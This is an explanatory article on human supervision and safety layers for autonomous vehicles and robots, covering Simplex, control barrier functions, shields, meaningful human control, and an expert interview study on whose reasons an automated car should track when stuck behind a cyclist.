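# Human supervision and human-reasons checks as a safety layer over autonomous systems

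## What a supervisory layer is and the two roles humans play in it

A supervisory layer is a separate part of an autonomous system that checks what the rest of the system does and can block, replace or reopen its decisions. Cars, drones and industrial robots can all have one. The software that plans and acts is often too large, or too dependent on machine learning, to verify in full, but a check on its behaviour can stay small enough to inspect.

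The base controller is the part under supervision. It plans the system's actions and carries them out unless something intervenes. The supervisory layer adds a monitor, which tests that behaviour, and a fallback, which is what the system does once the behaviour fails the test and the monitor has "fired". The test may be a physical limit (such as a minimum distance), a score for how well the behaviour serves the people it affects, or the judgement of someone who is watching. As a fallback, a car can brake, compute a new path, or hand the decision to a person, which researchers call deferral. Both the monitor and the fallback have to work, because a monitor that fires at the right moment does little good on a motorway if the fallback is to brake hard in front of a lorry.

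### The car behind the cyclist

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used one everyday case several times. An automated car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented a version of this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. In their version, the passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed, but the cyclist is riding at half that speed and no safe passing zone is in sight. The scene comes from a real road. *CARE Drive* (2026), a framework for testing whether vision language models (AI models that take in images as well as text) respond to human reasons in driving, also uses it. In that version,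 the automated vehicle stays behind the cyclist for an extended period.

The base controller is doing nothing wrong by the usual measures. A monitor that checks the distance to the cyclist won't fire, because the car keeps its distance, and neither will one that checks compliance with traffic law, because following is the lawful thing to do. But the passenger is running late, and the cyclist grows more uncomfortable the longer the car stays close behind. Only a test that includes these considerations, or a person who notices them, will detect a problem.

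Braking, the standard response to danger, is also a poor fallback here because it would only prolong the situation. The remaining options are to make a new plan that crosses the line or to ask someone with the authority to decide. The line is presumably there because overtaking into opposing traffic is dangerous. *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (2023) cites a study by German insurers in which the accident rate for overtaking was about 50% higher on two-way roads than where there was no opposing traffic.

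### A person on watch, or reasons written down beforehand

People use "human supervision" for two different arrangements. In the first, which engineers call having a human in the loop, a person approves, corrects or can stop the machine's actions while it operates. That person can be the monitor, the fallback or both. The levels of driving automation drawn up by SAE International, the engineering standards body, show the difference. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises level 2 as requiring the driver to supervise constantly and intervene as needed, which makes the driver both monitor and fallback. At level 3, the driver need only resume driving when the system requests it, so the software is the monitor and the driver is only the fallback.

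The fallback does not have to be in the car. In *Automated Vehicles*, a whitepaper for manufacturers and road authorities, Calvert, Johnsen and George describe a case similar to the cyclist one. Double-parked cars block the lane, and the automated car will not cross a solid line on its own initiative. A traffic management centre can then give it permission to cross in that one instance.

In the second arrangement, people contribute earlier, by writing down human reasons, the considerations that justify an action from the standpoint of the people concerned. Software then applies these reasons as a test with nobody watching. Calvert and colleagues give the simple example of a car whose sensors struggle in low light. Its designers can turn the reason "do not harm people" into a rule that the car drives itself only in sufficient daylight. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated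 Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) goes much further for the cyclist case. Its software keeps a running score for each stakeholder and makes the car replan when a score drops too low. A stakeholder is a person or body whose reasons the car is meant to respect, in this case the driver, the cyclist and the road policymaker.

Either arrangement can exist without the other. A level 2 driver who loses patience behind the cyclist, takes the wheel and pulls out is acting on whatever reasons come to mind, none of which anyone has written into the car. The Delft supervisor is the reverse case, since it needs no person at any point after the designers have finished. A layer can also combine them, for instance by having the software detect the problem and then ask the passenger "are you sure?", a buffer that Calvert and colleagues recommend in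 many cases. Or it can have neither, as with an emergency brake that responds to distance and speed alone. (Even that brake embodies somebody's choice of a safe distance, so the border between a physical limit and a written reason is not sharp. The daylight rule sits more or less on it.)

The two arrangements fail in different ways. A person may be distracted, slow, or short of information. A check against written reasons has no lapses of attention, but it covers only what people thought to include when they wrote the reasons. If the cyclist looks back and waves the car past, an attentive driver will understand, but a score computed from distances and times will not change.

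### Meaningful human control

The best-known demand for human control over autonomous machines comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and attack without anyone having to approve the strike. The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back at least to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British organisation Article 36 that argued for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. States have still not agreed on a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a legally binding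 one.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on before anyone had worked out what it required. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer says so, but left open what good control would be. The Delft work on driving builds on the definition that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

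Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia might see a person on the street who needs rescue and recognise the reason to help, but be unable to go out because their mechanism does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from this theory, treated the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and arrived at two necessary conditions.

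The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would be different too. This dependence is the most important part of the condition, and a good record is no substitute for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

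The second is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) shows how a car can fail this requirement without anyone intending harm. The manufacturer knows the limits of the driving software and passes responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the software, so neither of them meets both parts of the requirement.

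Neither condition mentions an operator at the controls, and writers on weapons have disagreed about whether one is needed. O'Connell and Asaro held that a human operator must decide, close to the moment, to start each individual attack. Roorda replied that a commander who has followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, keeps enough control without such an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since control in the moral sense can work at a distance in space and time. But they do not think the procedure is sufficient, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge the weapon or fail to feel that its actions are his own. They also deny that being in the loop is enough, since a person may be present and able to influence some part of the system but not the part that matters.

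Written reasons correspond only loosely to tracking, and a person in the loop corresponds only loosely to tracing. A designer who never sees the road can satisfy tracing, while a driver who has both hands near the wheel but doesn't know the software's limits does not. Meaningful human control also doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and they conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control. It tracks the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the blame can be traced to the commander.

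Assuming tracing holds, whether the car behind the cyclist is under meaningful human control depends on tracking. A car that follows for as long as the lines last responds to the authority that painted them, but not to the passenger or the cyclist, because it would do the same whether or not the meeting mattered or the cyclist minded. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected that an automated car could comply with all the rules of traffic at all times, and with some unwritten conventions some of the time, which on a plain reading keeps the car behind the cyclist. In their work on the supervisor, Suryana and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure to respond to driver and cyclist. Both readings fit the definition, because it requires a response to the *relevant* reasons but leaves open which reasons those are.

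### Three kinds of promise

People who build a supervisory layer will want to make promises about it. These promises come in at least three kinds, and confusing them causes problems.

One kind is a proof under assumptions. Suppose the car follows the cyclist at a steady 30 km/h, its brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second, and braking begins within half a second of the monitor firing. For speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *b*, the car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop, which here is about 4.2 metres plus 5.8. A monitor that fires as soon as the gap falls to 10 metres therefore guarantees that the car will not run into the cyclist, even if the cyclist stops instantly. The guarantee holds only while the assumptions are true. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the monitor still fires at 10 metres, but the car hits the stationary cyclist at about 21 km/h.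 *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking* aims for a guarantee of this kind for the harder manoeuvre of passing on a two-way road.

Another kind is a statistical bound from data. Suppose engineers run the car through 30 independent simulated encounters with a cyclist and see no collision. If the true collision rate were *p*, the chance of 30 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The engineers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than roughly one encounter in ten ends in a collision. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 clean runs. The calculation requires no knowledge of the brakes or the software, but it assumes that the simulated encounters resemble the real ones in kind and in proportion, so a bound from sunny afternoons tells us little about driving in rain.

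The last kind is a procedural promise that a person was, or will be, consulted. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records the British government repeating in the House of Commons that it planned no offensive system able to attack targets "without involving a human". The statement covers who takes part but not how well they choose. In the same speech, the government conceded that a few defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, and added that a person is always involved in setting the parameters of that mode. If setting parameters in advance counts as involvement, the promise allows a great deal of autonomy.

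These promises can support one another, but none can replace another. Brake tests on wet and dry roads, for example, give statistical evidence for the braking rate that the proof assumes. The proof about stopping distance does not cover whether the car should cross the line. Thirty clean runs are not proof, because a fault that causes a collision in one encounter out of twenty would go unseen in 30 runs about a fifth of the time. An operator in a traffic centre can approve the crossing, but that does not keep the opposite lane empty while the car pulls out. The log will record the same approval whether the operator studied the camera image or clicked without looking.

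## Enforcing limits that can be written down exactly

A supervisory layer can provably enforce a limit on quantities that the machine can measure and a model can predict, such as a car's distance from an obstacle or a delivery robot's position on the pavement. Even then, the monitor has to trigger well before the system reaches the limit.

A car with the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier stopping example needs 26.25 metres to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h), including 7.5 metres covered during the delay. If a stationary lorry is 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in recoverable states, meaning combinations of speed and distance to the obstacle from which the fallback still works. To do this, the Simplex architecture switches to another controller, a control barrier function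 corrects individual commands, and a shield blocks actions.

### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. The architecture pairs a base controller of any complexity with a simple controller that designers can verify. A monitor selects which of the two controls the system.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a layer around a neural network that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. Their fallback is a standard linear controller. They first needed to find the states (each made up of two angles and two angular speeds) from which the fallback can bring the rod back upright. No formula gives this region exactly, so they searched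 for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The ellipsoid contains every state *x* for which *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where the search determines the matrix *P*.

The number *x*ᵀ*Px* is then an index of instability, 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback. The network regains control only once the index drops below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

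If the state lies inside the region at the moment of the switch, the fallback is guaranteed to restore balance, even if the neural network is badly trained, broken or hacked. But the monitor only checks at intervals, and one bad command between two checks could carry the rod out of the region. To rule this out, the monitor has to predict the state one step ahead and switch if the *predicted* state lies outside. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left the prediction out, partly because their timing was tight and partly because the fallback can also recover from some states outside the region. They never saw the omission cause trouble in their experiments, which is good evidence that the pendulum is safe, but the proof is incomplete without the prediction.

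*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It assumes that the monitor's check never passes an unsafe action, and that from every state in some set the fallback has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. If these assumptions hold at the current state, the system takes a safe action whether the monitor accepts or rejects the base controller's proposal. An action that avoids a collision now can still make one unavoidable two seconds later, so the check must also test whether the fallback will still work afterwards.

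For the car approaching the lorry, the fallback is full braking, and the recoverable states are those with a gap of at least 0.5*v* + *v*²/12. The base controller can operate without restriction until its next command would reduce the gap below this minimum.

### Barrier functions: correcting each command

Under Simplex, either the base controller or the fallback is driving. A control barrier function leaves the base controller in charge and changes its commands as little as possible. The designers choose a safety measure *h*(*x*) that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge. For the braking car, leaving out the delay, *h* can be the gap minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/2*b*. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that each command *u* must meet:

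∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ( *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* ) ≥ −*α h*(*x*)

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. It combines how the system moves by itself, *f*(*x*), with the effect of the command, *B*(*x*)*u*. The positive constant *α* sets how fast the margin may shrink. Of all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the base controller proposed.

The inequality lets *h* fall quickly while *h* is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If *h* starts at a positive value *h*(0), it never drops below *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which is also positive. Engineers call such a safe set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) traces the argument to Nagumo's theorem, which concerns the direction of motion at the edge of a set. The main result in *Control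 Barrier Functions* (2019) is that if such a function exists for a system, commands that satisfy the inequality keep the system safe in this sense.

For the car and the lorry, the inequality works out as an upper limit on acceleration, *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1). At 15 m/s with *b* = 6 m/s², the filter allows the following (negative numbers mean that the car has to brake at least that hard):

| Gap to the lorry | Highest acceleration, *α* = 0.5 | Highest acceleration, *α* = 1 |
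|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.25 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −1.75 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | −4.75 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

Both settings keep the car safe in theory, but the smaller *α* makes it brake gently from much further away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar adjustable setting for systems that act in discrete steps. It ranges from checking only that the next step is safe to intervening early.

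Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. If the lorry pulls out 15 metres ahead, *h* is already negative and the car would have to brake harder than it can. Two limits can also conflict. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for systems whose equations and safety measures are linear. These tests certify in advance a region where the filter will always find a command.

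A filter can also keep a system safe while preventing it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with a base controller that would reach its goal from any starting point, and studies how the filtered system can instead stop elsewhere or go round in circles. The safety proof doesn't rule this out, because it only guarantees that *h* will not become negative.

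### Shields: blocking actions that lead to a broken rule

Some limits concern the order of events, such as "the car does not cross a solid line until the traffic centre has given permission". Linear temporal logic can express these limits exactly because it adds operators like "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how software can turn such a rule into a shield. The designers divide the facts in the rule into those the surroundings control, such as whether permission has arrived, and those the system controls, such as whether it steers left. The software then works out which actions let the system keep obeying the rule whatever the surroundings do. While the system runs, the shield replaces any proposed action that is not one of these.

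A toy version of the braking problem shows why this takes foresight. The car chooses a speed once a second, can change it by at most 5 m/s each time, and must never hit the lorry. It is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres from the lorry. If it speeds up to 15 m/s, it has 5 metres left after a second and will crash even if it then slows to 10 m/s. If it holds its speed, it has 10 metres left after a second, can slow to 5 m/s, and then stops with 5 metres to spare. The shield therefore lets the car hold its speed but blocks the acceleration, even though the car would not hit the lorry during that first second.

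A shield guarantees that every run obeys the rule, provided that the model behind it includes everything the surroundings can do. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should interfere as little as possible, overriding the base controller if and only if the system would otherwise be sure to break the rule. As with Simplex, the base controller can be a black box. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the main downside is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the paper's experiments, shielded learning agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

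### When the assumptions fail

All these proofs assume a correct model, disturbances of limited size, accurate sensing, computation that finishes on time, and a fallback (or a permitted command) that works from the current state.

An inaccurate model can break the guarantee. As in the cyclist example, a slippery road that halves the braking rate is enough. At 3 m/s² the car needs 45 metres to stop, so a monitor built on the dry-road figure fires at 26.25 metres and the car still hits the lorry at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though no component has malfunctioned. A barrier function with *b* = 6 has the same flaw, since at the edge of its safe set it relies on braking that the tyres cannot deliver. So does a shield whose model overestimates how quickly the car can slow down.

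Designers can allow for small errors if they can bound them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. Wind would then push a car only a limited distance into its safety margin, and the designers could widen the margin to match. But a margin sized for gusts would be too small if the car's braking rate were halved.

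A car's sensing also limits how fast it can safely drive. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose monitor detects obstacles with lidar, a laser range sensor. Its designers proved that the monitor will detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and from this they derived a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, though it also covers obstacles moving away, since they leave the car more room. The guarantee therefore covers a cyclist riding ahead of the car, but not an oncoming car during an overtaking manoeuvre.

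In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the longest round trip from sensor reading to neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, and the controller runs every 4 milliseconds. These measurements don't rule out a longer delay. Nesti and colleagues prepared for overruns by having the monitor check whether a new command has arrived.

The fallback may also perform worse than its designers expect. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its fallback steers towards a point on the path a metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. To find the recoverable states, they simulated 1,190,700 recoveries on random paths, and within the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. They then tested the layer on a track with sharp corners, using a base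 controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. This controller strayed up to 2.753 metres on its own and up to 0.936 metres with the layer. The second figure is within the limit but well above 0.681, because the corners produced situations that the random paths did not contain.

In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor's design relied on an assumption about the base controller. They drove a small rover down a corridor, and the monitor limited its speed when obstacles entered zones around it, then stopped it if they got too close. They set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They kept the side zones small to avoid many needless stops in the 2-metre-wide corridor, and justified this by noting that the neural network never commands more than 1 m/s. Then they simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The rover finished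 the course, with the monitor slowing it in the bends, but this was only one run, and the 1 m/s limit that had justified the small side zones no longer held.

### What caution costs

Always driving as if the road were slippery would make a car about a quarter slower than it needs to be on a dry road. To stop within 26.25 metres at a braking rate of 3 m/s², the car can drive at only about 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), while 54 km/h would be safe in the dry.

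The delivery robot lost more performance than that. After each switch, the fallback stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the simulations. On the track with corners, supervision cut the undertrained controller's mean speed from 0.805 to 0.500 m/s. The fallback alone was only 2% slower, at 0.490 m/s, and kept the robot closer to its path, always within 0.539 metres of it. The layer was worth having on a gently curving track, where a fully trained controller kept almost all its speed under supervision and was about 9% faster than the fallback.

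*Synergistic Simplex* tries to recover some of the lost performance. Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, and it takes no account of lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next one. The new design lets the monitor use the base controller's lane detection. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers the brakes, one in an adjacent lane only makes the car ease off the throttle, and the monitor ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in the next lane, made the base controller blind to it, and ran each version ten times in the driving simulator CARLA. No version collided. The unsupervised car finished every run, the old design finished one in ten, and the new one finished seven. (A run ended as soon as the car came to a full stop, so the old design's nine failures were needless stops and not necessarily cars stranded for good.)

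With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unsupervised car crashed every time and both supervised versions stopped every time, so neither finished. To address this, the new design also lets the monitor send the obstacle's location to the planner, which can then try again before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

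The new design depends on lane detection, which the old one did not. If the lane detector places a lorry one lane too far to the left, the monitor may not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and that the earlier guarantee did not cover this case either. Both points are fair, although by their own calculation the old design is at least as safe as the new one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues also forbid the monitor to use any output that the base controller's obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then disable both.

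Another way to be less cautious is to compute the recoverable region for the situation at hand. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) divided the bends a delivery robot might meet into ranges of curvature. For each range, they computed in advance the positions and headings from which a fallback can bring the robot back without straying more than 1 metre. As the robot drives, the monitor looks up the ranges for the stretch ahead and accepts only states that are recoverable in all of them. The resulting region is usually larger than one that has to suit every possible bend, and never smaller. They also gave the monitor two fallbacks, so the base controller can stay in control as long as either could bring the robot back. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13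 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

To test the layer, they reversed the base controller's steering and recorded how far the robot strayed. They varied how far ahead the monitor predicts before deciding whether to switch. The table gives the worst deviation in metres. In the first column, a simulated robot followed random paths and obeyed the same equations used to compute the regions. The other columns are for circular paths.

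| Prediction | Simulation with matching equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

When the equations matched the system being controlled, predicting a single step was enough, as the theory says. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray more than 11 metres from its path, although the limit was 1 metre. Only a prediction of 0.75 seconds kept it within the limit in every test. The longer prediction makes the monitor switch earlier, which removes some of the freedom gained from the larger regions. Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75 seconds by trial rather than from the proof, so the safety guarantee now rests partly on testing. They suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the equations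 so that a future version would not need such tuning.

### Why courtesy is different

Collision limits suit these methods because the quantities are measurable, the physics is well understood, almost everyone agrees on what counts as a breach, and there is usually a fallback. The 26.25-metre figure follows from the car's speed, delay and brakes, and an engineer who doubts it can check it on a test track.

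Suppose designers want the car to treat the cyclist and the passenger considerately, and decide that it may follow a cyclist for at most 60 seconds. They can write this limit down exactly, with *h* as the number of seconds left. But while the car follows, *h* falls by one every second whatever the command, so with *α* = 0.5 the inequality fails once fewer than two seconds remain. Overtaking would stop the countdown, but the double line forbids it. Dropping far back would also stop it and would probably please the cyclist, but it would make the passenger even later. No fallback satisfies everyone, and a shield that enforces the line rule would keep the car behind the cyclist until the line ends.

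The 60 seconds are also arbitrary in a way that the 26.25 metres are not. A nervous cyclist may mind after ten seconds, while another may not notice the car at all. Without a deadline, though, the rule would be too weak, because a car that must "eventually" stop following could follow for any length of time without breaking it.

Fairness is harder still to express as a limit on the current state. Whether a car gives cyclists as much room as it gives lorries depends on how it behaves over many encounters, and no single command need be the one that makes it unfair. (Designers can generate shields from moral reasons, but only after somebody has put those reasons into logical form.)

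Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They want the output of these models "independently checked wherever correctness can be formally specified". The distance to a lorry can be specified this way. So can a rule about following cyclists once someone has settled on 60 seconds, but proving that the machine keeps to the 60 seconds doesn't show whether doing so is courteous.

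## Choosing whose reasons count and finding out what they are

Before designers can choose a test of considerate driving, such as 60 seconds behind a cyclist, they have to decide which people's reasons the car should respect, which of those reasons count, and who may speak for those people.

### Who has a stake

The Delft supervisor for the cyclist case accounts for the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but other people's reasons could count too. One expert Suryana and colleagues interviewed worried about drivers stuck behind the automated car, and another about emissions, which affect people far from the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further with a fictional case. John is on his way home late at night when he comes to an accident and wants to drive on. His car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. The victims have no part in John's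 journey, but the car's designers consider their reasons because the law obliges passers-by to help.

Each stakeholder also has more than one reason. In one part of the interviews, the researchers described the cyclist as wanting a safe distance from the car. But a car that follows ten metres behind for five minutes may keep a safe distance and still be unpleasant for the cyclist. Three of the experts mentioned that cyclists may feel stressed when a car follows closely and doesn't pass.

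The passenger is in the car and can state her own reasons. The cyclist can communicate very little to the car beyond a gesture. The road authority has communicated only through a painted line, which shows that it didn't want people to overtake there, but not whether it would object to a car crossing briefly while the opposite lane is empty. Somebody therefore has to state the cyclist's and the authority's reasons for them in advance.

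### From moral norms to the brake pedal

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely they influence what the machine does. A society's moral norms and laws are the most distant, followed by people's plans, such as getting to a meeting on time, and then manoeuvres, such as overtaking. Intentions to steer, brake or accelerate are the closest. The last three correspond to the strategic, tactical and operational tasks in John Michon's 1985 model of driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio added the norms, which drivers share with everyone else.

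Distant reasons usually come earlier than immediate ones and are more complex. A plan to drive home breaks down into turns and lane changes, which break down into movements of the wheel and pedals. Whether a reason is distant or immediate depends only on its place in this order relative to other reasons. Someone on Earth who wants to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has an immediate reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

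The ordering helps designers see who typically holds which reasons. Governments express theirs through laws, while drivers have plans and immediate intentions. The ordering can also reveal a conflict between one person's reasons. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded to his immediate intentions, because it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also planned to arrive safely, and once he had stopped paying attention, the car could not carry out that plan, for instance by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

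The ordering does not show which reasons matter most. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a rule under which the car follows the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. This rule would keep the car behind the cyclist, because traffic law is more distant than the passenger's plan. They add that a different policy could favour individual freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

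### Reasons that justify and reasons that only motivate

A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, typically a belief combined with a desire.

Suppose the driver behind the cyclist is impatient to overtake because she thinks her meeting starts at nine. If her colleagues have moved it to ten, she has a motivating reason to overtake, but she isn't late, so lateness can't justify it. Another driver has no meeting but wants to overtake because he thinks cyclists don't belong on the road. He is right about the time and the traffic, but wrong to think his annoyance entitles him to overtake. The cyclist's growing unease is a reason to drop back or overtake, even if neither driver notices it.

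A car that tracked motivating reasons would try to overtake for both drivers, and try harder as they grew more impatient. If it tracked justifying reasons instead, it would have to find out when the meeting starts, and would give the second driver's annoyance little or no weight.

The tracking condition fits justifying reasons better than motivating ones. Someone with an irresistible craving for a drug has a strong motivating reason to take it, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons to stop. Writers on meaningful human control do not always mean justifying reasons, however. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Suryana and colleagues define reasons as considerations that justify an action, but some of their questions can also be answered with motivating reasons.

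### The Delft interviews

Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 experts on automated vehicles and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, traffic psychology, ethics and law.

The interviewer first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The experts then watched a video of the cyclist case, predicted what everyone would do next and explained why. They also named other factors that might influence the outcome and situations in which people's intentions might conflict. The interviewer later asked them to rank the passenger, cyclist and policymaker by importance, to rank three possible responses by the car,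 and to rate from 0 to 100 how well the car considered each stakeholder at seven moments of an overtaking manoeuvre. The published analysis covers the opening questions and the video discussion, but not the rankings or ratings.

The researchers split the transcripts into separate statements. For each one, they noted what the car should do, the reason for doing it, whose reason it was, and its level in the ordering from norms to operations. For example, "slow down near pedestrians" is a behaviour, and the reason for it is to keep vulnerable road users safe. Where an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers could infer one from context. They then grouped similar reasons into thirteen categories.

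Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), gives a revised account of the study with shorter names for the categories. The table uses these names and shows the levels at which the experts described what the car should do.

| Category | Example of what an expert wanted | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and signs | Normative, tactical, operational |
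| Social appropriateness | Avoid movements that feel threatening | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Drive smoothly to save fuel | Normative, strategic |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers come to accept the technology | Strategic, tactical |
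| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | All four |
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly so that pedestrians know they can cross | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings | Operational |
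| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver staying alert | Operational |

The last three rows look more like behaviours than reasons, since the reason to keep monitoring the surroundings is presumably safety. Suryana reports that the last four interviews produced no new categories, which suggests that the list was close to complete for experts like these. But five categories (the last three, environmental impact and acceptance) came from only one expert each, so another 18 experts might well have produced a somewhat different list.

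### What the experts said about the cyclist

Experts who predicted that the car would keep following mostly cited the law and safety. Five described the driver taking control to overtake, often to avoid being late.

Only the one legal specialist among the experts said that the car *should* keep following the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, even across the line, because staying behind could disrupt traffic, frustrate the passenger, stress the cyclist or make the public less willing to accept automated cars. The interviewer had asked what would happen, so opinions about what should happen came only from the experts who volunteered them, and the other seventeen cannot all be counted as favouring overtaking.

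The experts also had different situations in mind. One said that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist riding at less than 10 mph. Some assumed that a driver could take over. When experts assumed that nobody could, they added reasons such as emissions and public acceptance. A list of reasons that suits a car with a driver may therefore be too short for a car without one.

Across the interviews, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obeying the law as conditional, but they used safety to argue for both actions. One saw staying behind as a way to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought holding up traffic would create risk. A car with "safety" on its list of reasons must still estimate which risk is greater. Sometimes the relevant reasons may not determine what to do at all. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases are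 a problem for tracing as well as tracking.

### Can experts speak for cyclists?

None of the 18 took part as a cyclist or a lawmaker. For some ratings, the interviewer asked them to imagine being the cyclist the car overtakes, or a policymaker who sees the car cross the line.

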